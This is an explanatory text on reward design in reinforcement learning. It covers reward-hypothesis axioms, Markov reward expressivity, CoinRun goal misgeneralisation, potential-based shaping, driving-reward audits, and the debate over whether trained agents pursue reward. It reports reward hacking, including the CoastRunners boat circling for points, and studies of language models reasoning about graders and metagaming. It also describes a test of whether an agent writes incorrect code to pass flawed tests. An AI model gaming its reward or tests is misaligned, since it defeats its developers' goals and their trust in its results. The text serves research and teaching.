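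In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define each phrase of the hypothesis precisely, then work out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They neither confirm nor refute it.

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another, because environments and policies can be random. One objection is that human preferences are less orderly than this, since psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways in which people's choices depart from the standard model of rationality. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. That distinction is fair, but it does not help a designer whose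 goal is unclear.

On their account, a goal ranks policies only by the histories they produce, so two policies that produce the same histories are equally good, even if they would act differently in a situation that never comes up. A designer might reasonably disagree. If two controllers for a chemical plant behave identically as long as an alarm stays silent, the designer will still prefer the one that would respond to it. The reward can express that preference only if the alarm sometimes sounds.

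The "cumulative sum" is more flexible than the discounted return described earlier because its discount factor can change from step to step. The total is r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …, where γ₁ depends on what happened at step 1. Designers usually fix a single γ, which limits the preferences they can express. Bowling and colleagues cite an argument by Pitis that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

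Finally, a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the goal does. A goal can be expressed in this sense as long as such a reward exists, even if nobody can find it or no policy can learn from it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward, but it needs the designer's preferences as input.

### The five axioms

Given these definitions, a reward that depends only on the current step can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

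Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two gambles or judge them equally good. A designer may do neither, for instance when deciding how much justice to give up for how much mercy. If the designer judged two such options equally good, a small improvement to one would be enough to make it preferred, but often it isn't.

Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who notices such a cycle in their own preferences can usually fix it, but a group may not be able to. Suppose three raters rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any scores for the three responses will contradict at least one of these majorities, which matters to developers who pool many people's judgements.

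Independence says that if A is better than B, then any given chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the remaining probability leads to the same thing in both cases. Limits on averages violate this. Suppose a taxi company wants to carry as many passengers as it can while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A carries 40 passengers on 10 units. Plan B carries 80 on 14 units, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi stays in the garage. Plan A then averages 20 passengers on 5 units, and plan B averages 40 on 7. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems, which maximise one total while keeping others within limits, fall outside the hypothesis. The company could put a price on energy instead of setting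 a limit, unless the limit comes from a law or a battery.

Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who gives safety absolute priority will reject this. If A is a punctual trip, B a late one and C a fatal crash, such a designer prefers the late trip to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of a crash. Few people live by that rule, since they accept a small risk of a crash when they drive to appointments, but a designer may want it for some harms.

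Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected number. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the utility of the history after the step minus the utility before it, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, while standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

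A Markov reward needs the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If A and B are two possible futures, and the same step t comes before either, the axiom amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, an earlier step can shrink or remove the difference in value between two futures, but it cannot reverse their order. Earlier events often should reverse the order, though. For example, taking a dose of medicine may be better than not taking it, unless the patient took one a minute ago.

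### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that no Markov reward can express some simple tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learner, Bob. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each kind of definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

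A smaller version shows why. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and can press a left or a right button in each. Alice will accept always pressing left or always pressing right, but no mixture. She assigns reward a to left in room 1, b to right in room 1, c to left in room 2 and d to right in room 2.

| Policy | Reward over one visit to each room |
|---|---|
| Always left | a + c |
| Always right | b + d |
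| Left in room 1, right in room 2 | a + d |
| Right in room 1, left in room 2 | b + c |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, but the sums are equal. Discounting does not help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for every press, all four policies tie. If she rewards only left presses, always pressing right becomes the worst policy.

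Abel and colleagues checked how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose their goals at random, however, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often they face this problem.

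Alice can fix this by adding the missing history to the state. If the state includes the last button pressed as well as the room, she can give a reward of 1 for pressing the same button again and 0 for switching. The policies "always left" and "always right" then earn 1 on every step after the first, and any policy that switches earns less. However, remembering one press doubles the number of states, and remembering ten multiplies it by 1,024. Language models largely avoid the problem of missing history within a single response, because their state is the whole text so far, and a scorer that reads the finished response can reward consistency throughout it.

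Adding memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high but steady income. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. Suppose we score each policy by its mean return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always returns a total of 1, so it scores 1. This better policy has to remember the first payment, and if the state includes that payment, a Markov reward can make the policy optimal. But the variance penalty also violates independence, which adding memory does not fix. An even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0, even though a certain 1 is better than a certain 0.

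A designer also needs to know where the agent will operate. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. When a suitable reward exists, they show how to find it efficiently with linear programming. They tested the method on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where Alice, the designer, wanted the agent to be extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, produced behaviour slightly different from what she wanted.

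### One number or several

*Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different and bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, such as perception, language and social intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the assumption that this reward is a single number. They argue that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that designers should give them a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

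They argue that weighted sums, which *Reward is enough* offers as a way to combine objectives, can rule out a balanced policy. Suppose three policies for a delivery robot score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy, although many designers would prefer it.

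This limit applies to weighted sums more than to single numbers. A scorer that keeps both totals until the end of the attempt can give the lower one as the reward, which produces 0, 0 and 4. Absolute priorities better support Vamplew and colleagues' argument, because such priorities violate continuity and no expected total of a single reward can represent them.

Several rewards can also express tasks that one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. In the two-room task, suppose one reward gives +1 for left in room 1 and −1 for left in room 2, and another gives the reverse. If Alice requires both totals to be at least 0, she accepts always left and always right, and rejects the two policies that choose left in one room and right in the other. The restriction to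 deterministic policies matters because she would also accept a policy that tosses a coin in each room, since both of its totals average 0.

Even with several rewards, the robot has to choose one route, so it needs a rule for combining the rewards into a choice. If the rule satisfies the five axioms, a single reward can express it. Bowling and colleagues note that several rewards can therefore express more than a single reward only by violating at least one axiom. The theoretical disagreement is thus about whether a designer should accept the axioms.

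Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on the axioms. An agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adapt almost at once if the designer changes their relative importance, whereas an agent trained only on the combined number has to learn again. Their argument from biology is less convincing. They conclude that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single signal could give more weight to whichever is more urgent.

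A reward may also be wrong because the designer mistakes a means for an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for vacuuming, and the robot would then be rewarded even for vacuuming a floor that was already clean.

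### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn to pursue a means to an end when only the end is rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

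The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a different goal. It differs from reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score through behaviour the designer does not want. Here the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it.

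"Get the coin" and "run right to the end" earned the same 10 points in every training level. A policy-gradient update depends only on what the agent did and what reward it got, so the reward could not favour either goal. Which one the agent learned therefore depended on the tendencies of the network and the training method, and running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps of training. With the coin in random positions, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. Coins often lie on the way to the end of the level, and a baseline agent collected them in 55.50% of levels. The difference of 3.63 points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than an attempt to reach the coin.

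Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall rather than simply running right. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. They also examined the critic, the value function that guides training. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When the agent ran through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached it. Although the policy and the critic trained together on the same correct reward, neither learned to value the coin, and they learned different substitutes for it.

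Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze, where they placed a piece of cheese, the target, at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

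Sometimes the reward doesn't fully specify what the designer wants. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the training did not specify.

In another experiment, an agent behaved much as if it had confused means with ends. It earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

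These experiments used small networks and simple games, and the researchers designed the tests to separate the goals. They show that a correct reward is not enough, but not how often the problem occurs in larger systems. It is also debatable whether "run right" counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how well an agent's movements fit a model of something pursuing a reward with how well they fit a policy that pursues nothing. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the old location of its target was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers must rely on less direct evidence about what language models pursue.

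### The dispute over reward as the target

The CoinRun agent did not pursue the coin, and nothing suggests that it pursued the reward signal either. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we should not usually expect reinforcement learning to produce agents whose main aim is reward. Such an agent, which he calls a reward optimiser, would reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

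Turner bases this argument on how training works. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the rubbish and the bin. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes. A robot that cares about rubbish even has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train the robot to care about the button instead.

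The earlier policy gradient example with three possible answers fits this view, because the reward multiplied the update to the logits but was never an input to the policy. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a description of what is good.

Turner rejects the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not make that their main aim. The theorems that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

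Turner acknowledged some of the argument's limits. It concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) discusses the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero's search, for example, directly uses estimates of the final score to choose each move. A planner of this kind with an accurate model of its own reward would rate pressing the button very highly.

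The selection argument also assumes that reward always matches success at the task. If a scorer sometimes passes wrong answers, a policy that produces whatever the scorer passes earns more reward than one that does the task, and training will favour it, whereas the two policies in CoinRun earned the same reward. This does not prove that the trained policy will pursue reward itself.

Language models also differ from the robot in that they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

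Part of the dispute is about words. Turner describes challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after a talk. As Turner understood it, Bengio had claimed that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that the training process searches for policies with high reward, which Turner does not deny. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about the trained policies. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) distinguishes success metrics from target states. Training uses a success metric to change the agent, while the agent acts to reach its target states. Both processes go on at once in a system that keeps learning, as people do, but if a system stops learning when developers release it, only the pursuit of target states continues.

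### Evidence from language models

Some language models now reason explicitly about how a task is graded, and reinforcement learning has made them do it more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is given. OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased over part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in games and in tests of both capability and alignment.

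*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) notes that the increase in o3 took place before the model had any safety or alignment training, so safety training does not explain the increase in that model. The researchers also saw more reasoning about reward when they gave further capabilities training to models that had already been through safety training, but they did not investigate this in depth.

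More reasoning about grading is still weak evidence that a model pursues a high score for its own sake. A coding agent might write, "The hidden tests probably include an empty list, so I should handle that," but so might a programmer who simply wanted correct code. The agent might also be repeating a common phrase, or treating a high score as a sign that it has done what the user wants. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) criticizes the definition of metagaming for leaving it unclear what "the narrative of the scenario" is. This is a good criticism for training tasks, where the tests are often part of the task.

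*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a finer classification. In its test, a user claims to be one of the model's graders and then makes a request. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. The second model must support each finding with an exact quotation. Separating a mention from a reason is a clear improvement, although the reason a model writes down may not be what determined its answer.

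A stronger test would change what a model believes about the scoring and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) take up this problem with a method they call contrastive SDF. SDF usually stands for synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented documents to change its beliefs. If copies of a model hold opposite beliefs about what graders reward, and each acts on its own belief, the difference is hard to explain as just a habit of speech.

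The interpretation remains in dispute. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side cites this work as more rigorous evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The other side argues that Anthropic's Opus behaves as if it had an overpowering urge, because even when it concedes a point about its behaviour, it is nearly impossible to get it to act on the point. A model trying to satisfy the user or fool a judge would act on it. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall is a simple case of such an urge. The difference matters in practice because a model with a fixed habit will continue it after it stops being rewarded, while a model that pursues the score will look for new ways to get it.

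### What "the system optimises the reward" can mean

Someone who says that a coding agent optimises its reward may mean only that the company trained it to raise the expected reward. That is true by design, though training may end far below the highest possible reward.

They may instead mean that the agent's behaviour earns a high reward. A high pass rate on new tasks is good evidence of this, but only for similar tasks. For example, the CoinRun agent reliably collected the coin until the researchers moved it.

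Showing that an agent acts for the sake of the reward requires cases where doing the task as intended does not earn the reward. A developer could give the agent tests that contain a mistake, so that only incorrect code passes, and tell it plainly that the user wants correct code. If the agent writes correct code and reports the mistake, it is not behaving as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. If it reliably writes the incorrect code, it is behaving as one, provided that it does the same across many kinds of task and understands what the user wants. Neither result would show whether the developer's ordinary tests, which have no deliberate mistake, reward the software the developer wanted.

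## How scoring choices change the best behaviour

A designer who writes a reward by hand must decide what earns points, how many points it earns, how much to discount later points, and when an attempt ends. Any of these decisions can change which policy scores highest, even if training works perfectly.

One choice is how often to give rewards. A sparse reward is 0 almost all the time, such as one given only at the end of a chess game, while a dense reward gives the learner something at most steps. Designers often make a sparse reward denser by adding points for progress, which is called shaping, so that the learner gets some feedback before it first succeeds. But sparse rewards leave the learner free to find its own methods. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe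 how to play. The survey also warns that each added shaping term gives the learner something new to exploit.

### A race in numbers

Suppose a boat needs 200 steps to finish a race. Finishing earns 100 points, and targets along the course are worth another 100 in total. At one spot, the boat can also circle through targets that keep reappearing, collecting 15 points per 10-step loop. An attempt ends when the boat finishes or after 1,000 steps.

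A boat that goes straight to the finish earns 200, made up of 100 from the targets on the way and a finishing bonus of 100. A boat that loops 100 times earns 1,500, so finishing scores higher only if the bonus is more than 1,400.

Even a bonus that large does not produce a quick race. The boat can loop 80 times, which earns 1,200 points, and use the last 200 steps to finish. This scores 1,200 more than finishing at once, whatever the size of the bonus, because the boat gets the bonus either way. To get a quick race, the designer has to make delay lower the score, for example with a penalty on every step. The table compares four policies. In the last one, the boat hits no targets and runs onto rocks after 20 steps, which ends the attempt.

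| Finishing bonus | Penalty per step | Finish at once | Loop to the end | Loop 80 times, then finish | Hit the rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 2,800 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | −200 | −500 | −600 | −40 |
| 500 | 2 | 200 | −500 | −200 | −40 |

In the third row, the step penalties outweigh the rewards from looping, but also those from finishing the race. The best policy is to wreck the boat, because that stops the penalties. A penalty of more than 160 for hitting the rocks would fix this, as would the larger finishing bonus in the fourth row.

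### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in a real game, where a program was trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

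The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, so nobody had added them to guide the agent. A designer can remove a shaping reward and still train on the original reward, but removing the target points would have left little to train on.

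OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it could learn the usual goal of a race. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that if the similar games had only a small penalty for leaving the road, the program might wrongly learn to treat leaving the road as unimportant in every game.

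### Discounts, time limits and pass marks

The discount factor also affects which policy is best. In the invented race, suppose the target points come at a steady 0.5 per step on the course and 1.5 per step in the loop, with no step penalty. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 on the 200th step adds only 13.5 to the return. But discounting also makes looping before finishing less attractive, because looping delays the bonus. The table shows how large the bonus must be to make finishing at once the best policy.

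| Discount factor γ | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No bonus is large enough |
| 0.999 | 1,720 |
| 0.995 | 642 |
| 0.99 | 788 |
| 0.98 | 2,810 |
| 0.95 | 542,000 |

The discount factor γ sets how much the boat loses by waiting for a reward. The loss is small when γ is near 1, but a low γ makes a finish 200 steps away worth very little. If the designer lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, the bonus needed to make finishing the best behaviour would be nearly 700 times as large.

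The discount factor γ affects which behaviour scores best, but practitioners often choose it to make learning easier. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists discounting among the sources of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design. The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, the weight of a reward halves every 69 steps, which is about 7 seconds for a controller that makes ten decisions a second and over a minute for one that makes one decision a second.

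A shorter time limit reduces how much the boat gains by looping, but does not make finishing the better choice under this reward. The boat needs at least 200 steps to finish. Over 200 steps without discounting, looping gives a total reward of 300 and finishing gives 200. With a 200-step limit, a finishing bonus of more than 200 is enough to make finishing the better choice.

Changing a pass mark can also reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose that on another course, a wide route always takes 240 steps, while a shortcut between rocks takes 180 but wrecks the boat one time in five. If a pass requires finishing within 250 steps, the wide route passes every time and the shortcut passes 80% of the time. If the designer tightens the limit to 220 steps, the wide route never passes and the shortcut becomes the better policy. Results on the same side of a pass mark also score the same, so under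 the 250-step limit a boat that takes 249 steps scores as well as one that takes 150.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Designers can reward progress without letting an agent gain points by repeating a loop if they deduct as much for losing progress as they give for making it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they gave it points for getting closer to the goal and took none off when it moved further away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

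Suppose the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the goal, and the reward is 1 for each metre gained. Half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and earns about 60. The other half takes it about 60 metres further away, with no penalty. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each metre lost, a lap earns 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this fix. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure progress towards the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

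F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential at the end is always 0, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

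A loop starts and ends in the same state, so without discounting its extra rewards add up to 0. With discounting, the extra rewards from a loop of k steps from state s add up to −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s). The loop also delays the rest of the attempt by k steps, which changes the later extra rewards by just enough to cancel that sum.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the theorem with a bicycle in a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step forwards, moving forwards and then back gives a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can do better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forwards still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then totals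 −2, as it did before shaping.

In the boat race, the designer could replace the target points with a potential equal to the percentage of the course completed. Finishing would still earn 200 without discounting, and looping would earn nothing. But the progress rewards can change which policy scores higher if attempts can end before the finish. Suppose one policy always gets 90% of the way and stalls until time runs out, while another finishes 40% of the time and otherwise sinks at the start. With only the bonus of 100 for finishing, the second policy scores higher, averaging 40 against 0. With the progress rewards added, the first scores higher, averaging 90 against 80.

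The order reverses because the attempts end at different potentials. The course notes *Reward Shaping* correct this by subtracting the potential reached at the final step. This takes 90 from the boat that stalls and 100 from the boat that finishes, so the averages return to 0 and 40. The learner still gets immediate feedback on its progress during the attempt.

Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, because shaping leaves the gap between each policy and the best one unchanged. Ng and colleagues prove that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, and that a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out. For instance, points for targets might be harmless in a race with no loops.

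The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the original reward gives points for targets that reappear, the best policy after shaping is still to circle. Shaping may not speed up learning either, since a potential can steer the learner the wrong way. The ideal potential is the expected return from each state under the best policy, because the learner then has to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, but an estimate may help. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

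Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, a learner whose initial value estimates use the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. So this kind of shaping is much like giving the learner a first guess at those values. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, says that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

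### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well published rewards matched what people want from a car. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely, usually after detailed correspondence with their authors. They developed eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

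| What to check | What they found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a safety guarantee for it |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
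| Does it contain a loophole the policy can learn? | No catastrophic ones, but one car kept to the centre of the track even when another path was better |
| Does it omit something that matters? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
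| Is the full specification missing from the paper? | 9 of 10 left out part of the reward, discount, end conditions or step length |

The shaping terms rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. These rules of thumb for good driving can conflict with it. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues distinguish shaping terms from true costs, such as fuel. Giving up some fuel economy to avoid a collision is a good trade if the weights are right, but a shaping term can increase while the overall quality of the driving falls.

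The second check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards. They left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. This omission probably does not explain the result, because when a parked car scores 0, discounting shrinks the penalty for a later crash more than the points earned before it, which makes the crash look better.

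The third check was to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better than driving. Suppose a completed trip of 10 km scores 100, a parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes halfway scores 50 for progress before the collision penalty. With a penalty of 40, the crash scores 10, which is better than staying parked. With a penalty of 1,050, the crash scores −1,000, so driving and parking score the same when there are ten completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 105 km including the half-trip. To raise that distance to a million kilometres, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

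Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That driver's crash rate is a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, so real-world safety is not a fair standard for it, but the others were meant for driving.

A huge penalty for crashing can teach an unskilled learner never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting with a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. The designer then keeps a realistic reward as the definition of the task and uses the weaker penalties only for training. The results for these papers show that experienced researchers published rewards without making a comparison that takes a few minutes. They do not show how dangerous deployed systems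 were, because the papers reported research, not cars on public roads.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

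The researchers gave each reward as four numbers, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true goal is to not be hungry, which is [0, 0, 1, 1]. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents were not hungry over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again.

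The ranking of rewards at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at γ = 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When one reward did better than another at 0.99, it also did better at 0.8 only about 53 or 54% of the time, ignoring ties. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Changing the algorithm, tested on 107 rewards written by people, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

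Some rewards did far better with one algorithm than another. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced about 232,000 steps without hunger out of a possible million with the algorithm DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward for its large difference, so luck probably exaggerated the gap. In 30 further runs, the averages were still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the true goal [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best reward tested.

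These results count performance throughout training, so they partly measure speed of learning. Two rewards could lead to the same final policy and still rank differently. But designers also see how quickly an algorithm learns when they try a reward briefly and decide whether to keep it. Choosing rewards this way also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned for one algorithm may put the others at a disadvantage.

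Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the true goal, but 97% of participants added shaping. Although 83% submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task in the easiest layouts of the food and water, only 47% submitted one whose best policy solved it in every layout.

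One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. These values worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay at the water and remain hungry. In the smaller grid, the longest route to the food takes nine steps, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of completing it without becoming thirsty. Staying at the water gives a reward of 0.5 on most steps without the risk of that trip.

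The most common mistake was to rate each state by how good it seemed. Being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets a reward of 1, and being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good, so it also gets a positive reward. But the learner adds up its rewards over time, so a mildly good state it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one it has to travel to. In the study, 83% of the participants reasoned about states this way, while 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

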